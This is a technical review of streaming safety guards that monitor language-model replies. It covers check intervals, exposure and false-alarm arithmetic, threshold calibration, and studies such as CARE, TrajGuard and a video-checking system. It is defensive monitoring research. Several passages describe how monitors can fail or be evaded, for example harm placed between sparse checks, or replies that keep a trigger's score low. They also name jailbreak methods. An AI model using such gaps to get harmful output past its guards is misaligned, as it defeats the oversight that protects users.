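The two sides agree about prefixes that are already harmful, but disagree about text that is harmless so far and likely to become harmful. The user loses little when a guard stops a reply that would have turned harmful, so the drawback of acting early is stopping replies that would have stayed safe. The sets of 300 and 813 replies contain only unsafe examples, so neither can be used to measure that drawback.

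A direct test would be to let the watched model continue after a flag, with no user reading the result. Suppose a guard flags a reply at token 30, before any harm has appeared, and researchers have the watched model complete it 20 times from that point. If 19 completions are harmful, the flag was a good prediction, but if only five are, the guard would usually have stopped a safe reply. They should also have the model answer the same prompt 20 times from the beginning. If 19 of those answers are harmful too, the guard could have made its prediction from the prompt, and the first 30 tokens added nothing. StreamGuard's training targets come from a similar experiment, but with continuations from four models other than the watched one.

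Checking whether a guard is reacting to keywords requires a different test, one that keeps the words the same but changes their meaning. Lenin and colleagues found that their first version flagged "coke" when it meant the drink and "shoot" when it meant photography. A guard that can predict unsafe content should allow such phrases and still flag a dangerous procedure written in ordinary words. XSTest covers part of this, but it has fewer than 400 safe replies, so the 0.1-point difference between StreamGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B amounts to less than one reply.

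Among the published experiments, those using matched pairs come closest to a fair test, but the pairs have to be built carefully. In an early attempt, Lenin and colleagues used different models to write the safe and harmful replies for training. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, while the average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They think the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote each reply. Half the replies in matched pairs are also harmful, whereas a well-aligned watched model refuses most harmful requests. A guard that judges from the prompt would therefore raise more false alarms in use than it does on the pairs.

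## How much safety is lost when checks are less frequent?

When a guard checks a reply less often, the user may read more unsafe text before the software stops it. The guard may also miss an unsafe reply, for example because the reply's score rose and fell again between two checks. If the monitored model is an agent, it may send an email or a payment that can't be undone before the next check. The check interval affects each of these losses differently.

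### Text the user reads before the next check

Exposure is the amount of unsafe text a user sees before the software stops the reply. Suppose a guard checks every k tokens, the software shows each token at once, and the guard flags the first prefix it checks after the harm begins. If the harm begins at the j-th token after the last check, the watched model has written k − j + 1 unsafe tokens by the next one. That is k tokens if the harm begins straight after a check, and one token if it begins just before the next. If every position is equally likely, the average is (k + 1)/2. The guard then takes D seconds to reach its verdict while the model goes on writing v tokens a second, so

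mean exposure = (k + 1)/2 + v × D

Yu and colleagues measured a SentGuard check at 36 milliseconds, and their simulation included a speed of 80 tokens a second. At that speed, the model generates another 2.9 tokens during the check, whatever the interval between checks.

| Check interval | Mean exposure, text shown at once | Longest exposure | Wait for the first text with a hold-back buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
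| 10 tokens | 8.4 tokens | 12.9 tokens | 0.16 s |
| 50 tokens | 28.4 tokens | 52.9 tokens | 0.66 s |
| 200 tokens | 103.4 tokens | 202.9 tokens | 2.54 s |

On average, the user therefore sees about 8 unsafe tokens when checks run every 10 tokens, and about 103 when they run every 200, the default chunk size in NVIDIA's software.

With a hold-back buffer, the user sees none of this text, provided that the guard flags it at the first opportunity, but a longer interval makes the user wait longer. On average, a token reaches the user (k − 1)/(2v) + D seconds after the model wrote it, which is 0.09 seconds for an interval of 10 and 1.28 seconds for 200. In 1.28 seconds, the model writes about 102 tokens, almost exactly the mean exposure without the buffer, so the buffer in effect replaces each token of exposure with a delay equal to the time the model takes to write one.

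The formula probably underestimates exposure at long intervals, because harm tends to begin early. It began in the first sentence of 91% of the 813 unsafe replies that Qwen Team used to test timing. If harm begins at token 10 and the first check comes at token 200, the user sees about 194 unsafe tokens, nearly twice the average in the table. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes the same bias in existing test data, where few unsafe replies have much safe text before the harm. The report introduces a benchmark, SingStreamBench, that adds replies with more safe text first, including some that answer several harmless questions before an unsafe one.

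The formula also leaves out any delay before the guard's score passes its threshold. A delay of 15 tokens would raise the mean exposure by 15 tokens at every check interval, to 23.4 tokens with a check every 10. At this writing speed, SentGuard could check at most about every 3 tokens, which would reduce that mean from 23.4 tokens by only 3.5.

### Unsafe replies that the guard never catches

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) uses a definition of exposure that also covers misses. It counts the harmful frames a viewer has seen by the time the guard acts. If the guard never acts, it counts every harmful frame in the rest of the clip. The same accounting works for text. If R is the guard's recall and U is the number of unsafe tokens in a reply that nobody stops, then

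mean exposure over all unsafe replies = R × (mean exposure when caught) + (1 − R) × U

If a guard has 90% recall and an uninterrupted unsafe reply contains 300 unsafe tokens, checking every 200 tokens gives a mean of 123 unsafe tokens per unsafe reply, with 93 from replies the guard catches and 30 from replies it misses. Checking every 10 tokens lowers the mean to 37.5, but missed replies still account for 30 of those. Once the interval is this short, improving the guard's recall lowers the mean more than checking more often. Checking every 3 tokens would lower it to about 34, while keeping the 10-token interval and raising recall to 95% would lower it to 23.

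A longer interval between checks can also reduce recall, depending on the guard. A guard that reads the whole prefix can still flag earlier text at a later check, so if the software also always checks the finished reply, a long interval mostly delays the flag. A guard that reads only the latest chunk can't flag earlier text at later checks. A guard whose score rises for only a few tokens can also miss a harmful reply if no check falls within those tokens, though PGuard's long runs of high scores suggest that it would lose few flags at an interval of 10.

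### Text and actions that nobody can recall

The average number of exposed tokens doesn't reflect how much particular tokens matter. A password may take up fewer than eight tokens, so an operator whose mean exposure is eight tokens could reveal all of it before the guard's verdict arrives.

Frost's pattern-matching guard finishes its check before the software releases each chunk. He split texts into chunks in many ways and compared the guard's results with those of a reference program that checked all the text so far. The results matched in all of the roughly 202,000 cases, so splitting the text need not cause any misses for fixed text patterns. However, the user still receives the earlier chunks, which may contain the start of the forbidden passage.

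OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for its Guardrails library, recommends blocking, which means holding the whole reply until every guard has finished. The library does this by default, and NVIDIA's software also leaves streaming off by default. The OpenAI page describes streaming as fast but less safe. It claims "complete safety" for blocking, but this can be true only of content the guards recognise.

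Checks on an agent's actions should be scheduled by event instead of by token count. With a check every 50 tokens, the next one could come just after the agent has called a payment service, whereas StepGuard checks each proposed call before it runs. An operator could combine the two by checking the agent's ordinary text infrequently and adding a check before every irreversible action.

### More checks give more chances of a false alarm

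So far, shorter intervals have looked better for safety, at a cost in computation. But a single false flag is enough to stop a safe reply. If a guard wrongly flags a share f of safe prefixes, and its errors at different checks are independent, then after K checks

share of safe replies flagged = 1 − (1 − f)^K

Suppose f is 0.5% and a safe reply has 160 tokens.

| Schedule | Checks | Safe replies flagged if errors are independent |
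|---|---|---|
| Finished reply only | 1 | 0.5% |
| Every 10 tokens | 16 | 7.7% |
| Every token | 160 | 55% |

A chatbot that cut off more than half of its safe replies would be useless. The true figures are lower because errors at neighbouring checks are not independent. The prefixes at tokens 100 and 110 share the prompt and the first 100 tokens. If the guard wrongly flags a chemistry lesson at token 100, it will probably flag it again at token 110, but the user loses only one reply. Suppose the guard would flag each such reply at 8 of its 16 checks if the software let the reply continue. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check, the guard then flags 0.5% × 16 / 8 = 1% of safe replies, compared with 7.7% if errors were independent.

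Earlier results also suggest that repeated checks of the same reply are correlated. The four models that Li and colleagues ran at every prefix flagged at most 37% of safe replies. Hundreds of independent checks, at the models' rates on finished replies, would have flagged nearly all of them. Part of the difference arises because the researchers waited for several flagged prefixes before flagging a reply. But correlation must explain much of it, since hundreds of independent checks would usually produce several flags too.

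The false-alarm rate per check also changes with the length of the prefix. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests guards that detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to hijack a model. The researchers chose 300 starting points in the middle of contracts and ran each guard on passages of 24 lengths from each point, the shortest being 2 tokens. Most guards flagged almost nothing at any length, but DeepSet and DistilBERT were flagging nearly everything by 16 to 24 tokens. PG1-86M flagged many short passages, but its flag rate fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens.

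A guard like PG1-86M would raise many of its false alarms in the first few checks of a frequent schedule, and a schedule that began at token 100 would avoid them. These guards judged contracts, so the lengths may not apply to chatbot replies. But the result rules out treating f as a constant for every guard. Even a pattern-matching guard can misjudge a prefix because of where it ends. As Frost points out, a word boundary at the end of a prefix can disappear when the text continues. For example, a pattern for the word "meth" could match a prefix that ends partway through "method".

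One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second flag, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.5% of checks, two flags in a row would occur in only about 0.4% of safe replies over 160 checks. The real improvement is smaller because errors are correlated, and whatever caused one false flag is likely to cause the next. Waiting also adds a full check interval to the exposure, which is 10 tokens when checks run every 10 tokens and 200 when they run every 200. Waiting for a second flag therefore suits frequent checks much better than sparse ones.

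### Comparing schedules at the same false-positive rate

If an operator moves from one check per reply to 16 and keeps the same threshold, the guard will catch more unsafe replies but also flag more safe ones. Lowering the threshold of the single check would have the same two effects. To find out whether the extra checks themselves help, the operator has to compare the two schedules at thresholds where both flag the same share of safe replies.

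Published results often can't be used to compare checking frequencies at the same false-positive rate. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images, interrupted 95% of harmful answers when it checked them sentence by sentence. The researchers chose the threshold for early interception, and they say it is looser than the one they used to measure recall at a low false-positive rate. The 95% therefore can't be compared with the stricter results to learn what checking each sentence adds. Matching false-positive rates may even be impossible for some guards. A reasoning guard in the same paper gave scores so close to the two extremes that it left no useful range for adjusting the threshold.

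*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a calibration method that can allow a fair comparison of two schedules. At each check, the guard estimates the probability that the text is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time that probability falls below a threshold λ. Because a single alarm stops a safe reply, only the lowest score in each safe reply matters for calibration.

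The operator collects n safe replies, sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and chooses the largest λ for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where m is the number of those replies that the monitor would flag. With 999 safe replies and a limit of 1%, m can be at most 9. The operator finds the lowest score in each of the 999 replies, sorts these scores from low to high, and can raise λ as far as the tenth. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the limited size of the sample.

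To compare two schedules, the operator would repeat the calibration for each, using only the scores from that schedule's checks. The tenth-lowest score might be 0.40 with a check every 10 tokens and 0.70 with a check every 200. With those scores as thresholds, each schedule should flag no more than about 1% of safe replies. The operator can then compare recall and exposure on a separate set of unsafe replies.

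The more frequent schedule isn't necessarily safer. For example, an unsafe reply might get only a mildly suspicious score from the guard, settling at 0.55. The sparse schedule flags it, perhaps 150 tokens late, but the frequent schedule never does, because its threshold has to be low enough to tolerate the worst of many scores. However, frequent checks would catch a short passage that scores 0.20 and lies between two sparse checks. Which kind of reply is more common depends on the guard and the traffic, and has to be measured.

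#### What the guarantee covers

The formula keeps the false-alarm rate below ε on average over possible calibration sets, but a particular set could still give a threshold that flags too much. A second version limits the rate for all but a chosen small fraction of calibration sets, but it uses a lower threshold and therefore has lower recall. It is the safer choice for an operator who will calibrate only once.

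Both versions assume that future replies resemble the calibration replies. They also need more data as the limit gets stricter. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 safe replies, and the threshold must then flag none of them. An operator who cares more about misses can use the same procedure on unsafe replies to limit the share missed, but this does not limit the false-alarm rate.

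Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on maths solutions, on conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and on FineHarm. They didn't vary the check interval, but they did make the same kind of comparison between a signal that requires extra computation and one that doesn't. The first signal came from a separate 7-billion-parameter model that evaluated each step of a maths solution written by Mistral-7B. The second was the lowest probability that Mistral-7B had given to any token in the step. At a false-alarm rate of around 30%, the separate model's signal detected over 90% of wrong solutions, while the token-probability signal detected about half.

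Recall also depended heavily on the guard. Li and colleagues' 1.5B monitor, which had been trained on FineHarm, had close to 100% recall on that dataset, while Llama Guard had below 80% on the conversations. On the maths problems, a single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complicated method that learns a separate model for each step detected more of them, but much later.

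The comparison of signals used false-alarm limits from 5% to 50%, far above what a public chatbot could accept. Anthropic's final cascade refused 0.05% of traffic. The signals' ranking at 30% might not hold at such low rates, where the threshold depends only on the few safe replies that look most suspicious. The method also uses the same threshold at every position in a reply. Schirmer and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for each step as future work, and a guard like PG1-86M, which misjudges mainly short texts, would probably benefit from them.

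### CARE: stopping the checks after one correction

In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a system that rewrites unsafe text instead of ending the reply. They compared two versions, one that stops checking after its first correction and one that continues.

CARE holds back the latest 40 tokens and checks the whole reply so far every 20 tokens. If the guard flags it, the software deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the watched model's cache to its state before them, and the model writes a replacement. Such a deletion matters because, as the paper on video generation explains, a harmful chunk remains in the generator's stored state and pulls later chunks towards it, so changing the instructions alone doesn't remove the harm. In the main tests, CARE makes up to five attempts and lets the reply continue if all of them fail.

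The researchers generated the replacement text with contrastive decoding. At each step, the watched model scores every possible next token, and the software subtracts α times the scores given by an "uncensored" copy of the model. Tokens that the uncensored copy scores highly become less likely, and a larger α makes the correction stronger. The simplified version of CARE makes one correction, then keeps subtracting the uncensored copy's scores for the rest of the reply without checking again.

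Hu and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen2.5-7B with prompts from BeaverTails. They measured the wait in tokens, counting the first 40 and 40 more for each replacement.

| Strength α | Harmful replies, checks continue | Harmful replies, checks stop | Waiting tokens, checks continue | Waiting tokens, checks stop | Change in waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06% | 10.72% | 66.2 | 39.9 | −40% |
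| 0.25 | 9.76% | 10.72% | 65.4 | 39.9 | −39% |
| 0.50 | 9.17% | 9.53% | 65.5 | 39.9 | −39% |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 9.57% | 62.3 | 39.9 | −36% |
| 1.00 | 4.57% | 3.54% | 57.7 | 39.9 | −31% |

The simplified version cuts waiting by 31% to 40%. Its average wait stays at about 40 tokens, presumably because text written after the correction can go straight to the user without a check.

The effect on safety is less clear. Stopping the checks raised the share of harmful replies by between 0.4 and 2.3 percentage points at the first four strengths and lowered it by 1.0 at the highest. Hu and colleagues think that one strong correction for the whole reply may be more reliable than repeated short ones. Chance could also explain the difference. The percentages for the full version fit a test of about 330 replies (33 of 328 is 10.06%, for example). In a test that small, the 2.3-point increase at α = 0.75 would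 be about seven replies and the 1.0-point decrease three or four.

The strongest correction also made the answers worse. A judge model compared each answer with one from GPT-4o. At α = 1, CARE's win rate was 49.6% with continued checks and 45.4% without them. At the three weakest settings, the two win rates were within one percentage point of each other.

Only the comparison at α = 0 isolates the effect of continued checking. At that setting the subtraction does nothing, so both versions let the model try again and differ only in whether the guard keeps checking and correcting. Continued checks lowered the share of harmful replies from 10.72% to 10.06%, a difference of about two replies. Without any guard, the share was about 12% in the researchers' preliminary test. The benefit is probably small because the replacement is often harmful too, and after five failures CARE lets the reply through.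 Ending the reply at that point, which the researchers propose as future work, might help far more than changing the interval.

The same classifier triggered the corrections and graded the finished replies. Any harm it couldn't detect therefore counted as safe in both versions, so the true shares of harmful replies may be higher.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the hold-back buffer from 20 to 60 tokens. Since CARE checks twice per buffer, the interval between checks grew from 10 to 30 tokens. The harmful share fell as checks became less frequent, reaching about 1% when users waited an average of 120 tokens. This doesn't mean that less frequent checks are safer, because a longer buffer also lets the software delete more of the harmful passage and gives the model more room for its correction, which in this experiment was a written self-criticism. More attempts with a 20-token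 buffer reduced the share only to about 4.5%. For a system that rewrites text, the amount it can still delete may matter more than how often it checks.

Qwen Team later replaced CARE's guard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which needs less compute for repeated checks. This changes the guard as well as the compute used for checking, so the results don't measure the effect of the interval between checks either.

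### Experiments that change only the interval

No one seems to have published an experiment that runs one guard model at several check intervals and reports recall, exposure and cost at a matched false-positive rate. The closest is in *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which is older and tests a simpler kind of check. Its system compares possible continuations with stored examples of forbidden text and rejects any continuation that is too similar. If it rejects them all, it goes back to the previous check and tries again.

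The researchers used two tasks. In one, GPT-2 continued 284 prompts that tend to produce insults, adding up to 50 tokens to each, and an online service scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1. In the other, LLaMA-13B continued 100 passages from well-known books, adding up to 200 tokens to each, and the researchers counted how many tokens matched the original text in order.

| Schedule | Toxicity | Time per prompt | Tokens copied from the book | Time per prompt |
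|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.788 | 0.12 s | 11.1 | 17.6 s |
| Every token | 0.106 | 0.72 s | 3.5 | 34.5 s |
| Every 5 tokens | 0.132 | 0.52 s | 4.7 | 31.3 s |
| Gaps that double | 0.163 | 0.51 s | 5.5 | 27.6 s |

Checking every 5 tokens kept 96% of the reduction in toxicity and 85% of the reduction in copying. Checking at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on kept 92% for toxicity and 74% for copying. Dong and colleagues also tried a schedule that adapts to the text, which did better than the other two on both tasks. Sparse checks may work less well against copying because the texts are longer and a copied passage can begin anywhere in them.

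The savings were smaller than the intervals would suggest. Checking every 5 tokens instead of every token cut the time the system added by a third on the toxicity task and by a fifth on the copying task. On the copying task, 200 tokens should need 40 check positions, but the system averaged 91 because it went back to an earlier check about 17 times per reply. When checks were further apart, the model had more chance to produce unwanted text between them, and the system had more text to replace. A guard that ends an unsafe reply instead of replacing text would avoid this extra work, so it could save more time.

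Dong and colleagues do not report recall, false-positive rate or exposure. They measured only how bad the final text was, and because the system replaces bad text, this is weak evidence of what a user would read before a guard stopped a stream. The similarity threshold was the same for every schedule, so the more frequent checks may also have rejected more harmless text. Perplexity, a measure of how natural the text is, showed no clear trend, but it is a poor substitute for counting those rejections.

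Other related experiments don't isolate the effect of checking less often. *Predict, Don't React* reports that StreamGuard performed about as well when only some of the tokens were labeled for training, as long as many of the early ones were. StreamGuard still made the same number of checks in use. SentGuard outperformed Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks every token, but the two were trained on different data, so the lead could come from the guard rather than the schedule.

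## Can checks be placed where the risk is?

On a fixed schedule, a guard checks a harmless reply as often as a dangerous one. A dynamic schedule uses a lightweight signal, such as a probe's score, to decide when to run the next compute-intensive check. It works like a cascade inside a single reply. Yu and colleagues' SentGuard also checks at irregular positions, but it chooses them by punctuation rather than risk.

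### The scheduling loop

The software updates the cheap signal at every token. It runs the costly guard when the signal reaches a threshold, or when too many tokens have passed since the last check:

```
gap = 0
for each new token:
    risk = update_cheap_signal(token)
    gap = gap + 1
    if risk >= threshold or gap >= max_gap:
        gap = 0
        if costly_guard(prompt, reply so far) == "unsafe":
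            stop the reply
```

In an invented example, a 12-step reply turns harmful at step 9. The threshold is 0.6, the maximum gap is 5 steps, and the compute-heavy guard flags any prefix that contains harmful text.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk signal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
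| Dynamic schedule | | | check | | | | | check | | stop | | |
| Every 4 steps | | | | check | | | | check | | | | stop |

The signal crosses the threshold at step 3 for a harmless reason, and the compute-intensive guard lets the reply continue. At step 8 the maximum gap forces a check. At step 10 the signal crosses the threshold again and the guard stops the reply, one step after the harm began. The fixed schedule also makes three checks but stops the reply three steps late. A fixed interval of 3 would have done better here because one of its checks happens to fall on step 9. Over all possible starting points for the harm, though, it would be one step late on average. It would also make four checks on a safe reply of this length, whereas the dynamic schedule would make two if the signal never crossed the threshold.

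The signal must take very little compute because it runs at every token. *Kelp* (2025) reports less than 0.5 milliseconds per token for its 20-million-parameter probe. A false alarm leads only to another check, as in a cascade, so the threshold can be loose. An operator could use the calibration method of Schirmer and colleagues to set it so that up to 10% of safe replies trigger a check.

A signal from a single token may be too noisy, though. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) studies a similar loop for maths problems, in which a small model writes the solution and calls a larger model when the solution seems likely to fail. The small model's uncertainty at one token barely predicted failure. Its AUC, the chance that a failing solution scores higher than a correct one, was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features of the whole solution so far, such as how much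 the uncertainty varied, predicted failure better. Wrong answers to maths problems are not unsafe text, but the result is a reason to base a trigger on several tokens.

### TrajGuard: a trigger from the watched model's activations

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, built such a trigger for text. They ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions through the watched model and recorded its activations in eight layers. In each layer, the two sets of instructions define a safe region and an unsafe one. As the model writes a reply, TrajGuard measures how far each token's activations lie from the centre of each region, allowing for how widely the examples spread:

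r_t = distance to safe region − distance to unsafe region

A higher r_t means that the reply has moved towards the unsafe region. TrajGuard averages r_t over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It blends the result r̄_t into a running score:

p_t = 0.2 × r̄_t + 0.8 × p_(t−1)

When p_t stays at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row, the software pauses the reply and calls a judge. In the main experiments, the judge is the watched model itself, instructed to answer only "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". If the answer is "SAFE", the software resets the score to zero and the reply continues.

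This smoothing delays the judge. If r̄_t is 25% above the threshold, the running score takes 8 tokens to rise from zero to the threshold, so the judge can't run before token 10. The same delay follows every reset.

The researchers tested 12 jailbreak methods on four watched models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests per method. On average, about 65% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 5% with TrajGuard. Qwen3Guard reduced the rate to 8%, but it checked only the prompts, so this comparison doesn't show how TrajGuard compares with other guards that check replies.

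For most attack methods, TrajGuard stopped the reply after 18 to 33 tokens and called the judge about once. DeepInception took the longest to detect, at about 86 tokens on average, or two thirds of the longest reply the test allowed. The hardest methods needed at most 1.37 judge calls per attack. These token counts start at the beginning of the reply, not where the harm begins.

Safe replies rarely triggered the judge. It ran an average of 0.06 times per reply on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 0.47 times on XSTest, where harmless prompts contain alarming words. Both rates are well above the 0.5% of safe scores that exceed the threshold, because a reply has many tokens and any of them can score above it.

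Liu and colleagues also removed each part of the system in turn:

| Version | Added false positives | Added time per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone, stopping the reply itself | 18.4% | 0.8 ms |
| Judge every 40 tokens, no trigger | 1.0% | 750.2 ms |
| Judge only when triggered | 1.0% | 189.9 ms |

The trigger is too inaccurate to stop replies on its own, but it cuts the added time by three quarters compared with checking every 40 tokens, and the false positives stay the same. The paper does not give the share of attacks that the 40-token schedule caught. The saving is therefore clear, but its price in safety is not. (The paper also gives TrajGuard's overhead as 5.2 milliseconds per token, which would be 666 milliseconds for a full 128-token reply. The two timings fit together only if replies averaged about 37 tokens.)

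The number of crossings required to call the judge has a large effect. When one was enough, only 2% of attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded, but the added false positives rose from 1.5% to 8.9%. Requiring five lowered the added false positives to 0.8% but let 10% of attacks through. Because the judge also makes mistakes, calling it more often stops more safe replies.

### A fixed checking budget for streamed video

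The most complete comparison of where to put checks is for video, not text. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* uses a generator that releases a clip in seven chunks, most of them 12 frames long, or three quarters of a second. A small network reads the generator's activations for each chunk and produces a risk score in 1.8 milliseconds. If the score crosses a threshold, the software holds the chunk back until a compute-intensive checker has evaluated it. For this checker, the researchers tried both a set of image classifiers, which evaluate frames separately, and a video language model, which evaluates the chunk as a moving scene.

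The test covered 599 streams, 225 from harmless requests and 374 from unsafe ones. The last column gives the average number of harmful frames, out of 81, that a viewer of an unsafe stream would see.

| Chunks checked | Checker | Frames checked, safe stream | Frames checked, unsafe stream | Harmful frames shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 46.25 |
| All | Image classifiers | 80.3 | 45.6 | 9.36 |
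| Triggered | Image classifiers | 5.1 | 31.3 | 8.26 |
| All | Video model | 80.1 | 32.6 | 0.91 |
| Opening chunk only | Video model | 9.0 | 9.0 | 13.40 |
| Random | Video model | 4.8 | 4.3 | 37.20 |
| Random, larger budget | Video model | 40.3 | 21.4 | 7.69 |
| Triggered | Video model | 5.3 | 21.7 | 2.35 |

With the image classifiers, triggered checks leave about one more harmful frame than checking every chunk (8.26 against 7.27), but they cut the checking of safe streams to a sixteenth. Both figures come from versions that hold each chunk back until it has been checked. An earlier version that checked every chunk left 9.36 frames because it released each chunk before checking it. That early release explains why it did worse than triggered checks, even though its checks included all of theirs.

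The video model gives a clearer result. The gap between 2.35 and 37.20 frames is very large, but part of it arises because the researchers matched the number of frames checked on safe streams only. On unsafe streams, the triggered schedule checked five times as many frames as the random one. This is a fair comparison if most traffic is safe, since a trigger is meant to send more checks to unsafe streams. The table also compares the schedules when they check nearly the same number of frames on unsafe streams. Random checks of 21.4 frames left 7.69 harmful ones, while triggered checks of 21.7 left 2.35, so the trigger also places checks at better moments within a stream.

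The video model helped define which frames counted as harmful. This could have favoured schedules that use the model, so the researchers relabelled the streams with an unrelated guard model. Under the new labels, triggered checks left 0.66 harmful frames and random checks left 21.92. In 70 streams that people labelled, the figures were 3.1 and 39.1.

The result depends on the unsafe requests being easy to detect. Nearly all of the 374 unsafe prompts name the requested harm, and a single check of the prompt blocked 366 of them. The other eight produced no harmful video, so on this test a prompt check alone would have left no harmful frames.

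For streams three times as long, triggered checks left 8.78 harmful frames, random checks left 116.49, and checking every chunk left 2.09. The advantage of triggered checks over random ones tripled, as the paper emphasises. But the number of extra harmful frames they left, compared with checking every chunk, grew more than fourfold, from 1.44 to 6.69.

### What may carry over from video to text

The division of labour should carry over, because TrajGuard found the same pattern in text. In both systems, the lightweight signal was too weak to justify stopping anything by itself but good enough to choose when to check. The threshold mainly controlled how much checking each system did.

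The very poor result for random checks probably won't carry over to text guards. At the small budget, safe video streams got less than half a check each on average, so most had none. A text guard can run more checks, and it can also catch earlier harm by reading the whole prefix, whereas the video checker judged only the current chunk.

Harm may also last longer in video than in text, where a stolen password may take up only a few tokens. From the first harmful chunk to the end of the video stream, 92% of chunks were harmful, so a trigger that missed the start often had more chances to catch the harm. This persistence probably explains why a running total of risk scores did no better than the latest score alone when the video model made the final decision (2.43 harmful frames against 2.35). TrajGuard needed smoothing, but its signal comes from single tokens, while each video score already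 covers a whole chunk.

The video checker takes 0.32 seconds per chunk, and the generator takes 1.87 seconds to make one, so checking every chunk adds about 17% to the computing time, which is enough to make skipping most checks worthwhile. In text, an operator whose only guard is a probe would save almost no computing time by skipping checks. A dynamic schedule makes sense when the final decision needs a large guard or one that writes out its reasoning.

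### When the trigger stays silent

A dynamic schedule depends on the quality of its trigger. If the signal never crosses the threshold, it never triggers the compute-intensive guard, however accurate that guard is. In the 12-step example, if the signal had stayed at 0.4 from step 9 onwards, the next forced check would have been due at step 13, after the end of the reply.

In one video experiment, the researchers replaced the request partway through 360 streams, usually with an unsafe one. Without checks, viewers of the streams that turned to unsafe requests would see 10.93 harmful frames on average. Triggered checks reduced this to 6.63, random checks to 9.66, and checking every chunk to 1.48. The video model that ran the checks could recognise most of the harm, so about 5 of the 6.63 frames got through because the trigger didn't call it. The researchers attribute this to the generator's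 cache, which still held the harmless opening, so the activations changed later than the picture. A text attack that begins with a long harmless passage might have a similar effect on a probe.

Retraining the trigger on the missing kind of example helps somewhat. On another set of requests, which never named the harm, it lowered exposure from 3.89 frames to about 2.7, compared with 2.03 when every chunk is checked. But an operator can retrain only on failures that someone has noticed.

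TrajGuard's remaining failures seem to come at least as much from its judge as from its trigger. Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard that they had trained on two difficult attack methods, Cipher and DeepInception. On Vicuna-7B, DeepInception's success rate fell from 16% to zero. The trigger hadn't changed, so it must have called the judge on all of the attacks that had previously succeeded. Cipher's success rate fell from 13% to 7%, and either part could be responsible for the remaining 7%. None of these attacks was designed to fool the trigger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence could search for replies that keep the score low.

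#### The cost of a safety net

An operator can add checks that don't depend on the signal. The table covers a 1,000-token reply in which the trigger never fires, assuming a compute-heavy guard that flags the harm at the first check after it appears.

| Remedy | Checks per reply | Average unsafe tokens before a check |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap of 200 tokens | 5 | about 100, never more than 200 |
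| Random check with 0.5% chance at each token | 5 on average | about 200, with no fixed limit |
| One check on the finished reply | 1 | all of them |

For the same number of checks, the wait for the next check is about twice as long with random placement as with a rule that limits the gap between checks, because random checks sometimes cluster and leave long stretches of text unchecked. But an attacker can't predict where random checks will fall. This matters most for a guard that reads only recent text, since an attacker who knew the positions could fit a short harmful passage between checks.

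All three remedies can cancel much of the saving. TrajGuard called its judge an average of 0.06 times per ordinary reply. Adding a check on every finished reply would raise that to about 1.06, slightly more than the one call per reply needed to check only finished replies. A maximum gap of 100 tokens between checks would also add about one check to each reply that reaches the 128-token limit. In the seven-chunk videos, forcing a check after every third chunk would add 24 checked frames to a safe stream that otherwise needs about 5.

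The operator could use less compute by checking a random 5% of finished replies, which adds 0.05 checks per reply on average. This would do little to protect the users who receive the other 95%, but it would let the operator estimate how often the trigger misses harm and collect examples for retraining.

Neither TrajGuard nor the video system includes a maximum gap, extra random checks or a final check, so there are no results for a trigger with any of these remedies. Researchers have tested some of them without a trigger. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares random checks with a single check at the end. Its method, SafeProbing, appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the prefix, then measures how likely a fine-tuned version of the watched model is to continue with "illegal and unethical".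 If that likelihood is high enough, the software replaces the reply with a refusal.

The table gives the share of attacks that failed, averaged over three jailbreak methods (AutoDAN-Turbo, ReNeLLM and DRA).

| Checks | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 10.5% |
| Finished reply only | 41.1% | 84.5% |
| Random 5% of tokens | 89.3% | 96.9% |
| Random 20% of tokens | 93.2% | 97.8% |

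Randomly checking 5% of tokens worked nearly as well as checking 20%. The final check was much weaker, especially on Qwen. This result probably understates how well final checks work in general, because SafeProbing's signal fades as the model writes past the harmful passage. A guard trained on finished replies should do better. The threshold was the same in every row, so part of the gain from more checks may come from flagging more text. With checks at 20% of tokens, SafeProbing refused 18 harmless XSTest prompts on Qwen and 11 on Mistral.

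SafeProbing also makes far more checks than a backup should need. At a 5% rate, it checks a 1,000-token reply about 50 times, using a checker as large as the model being checked. The results support using random checks on their own, but random checks that back up a trigger would have to work with perhaps a tenth as many.

### Combining a distilled guard with a dynamic schedule

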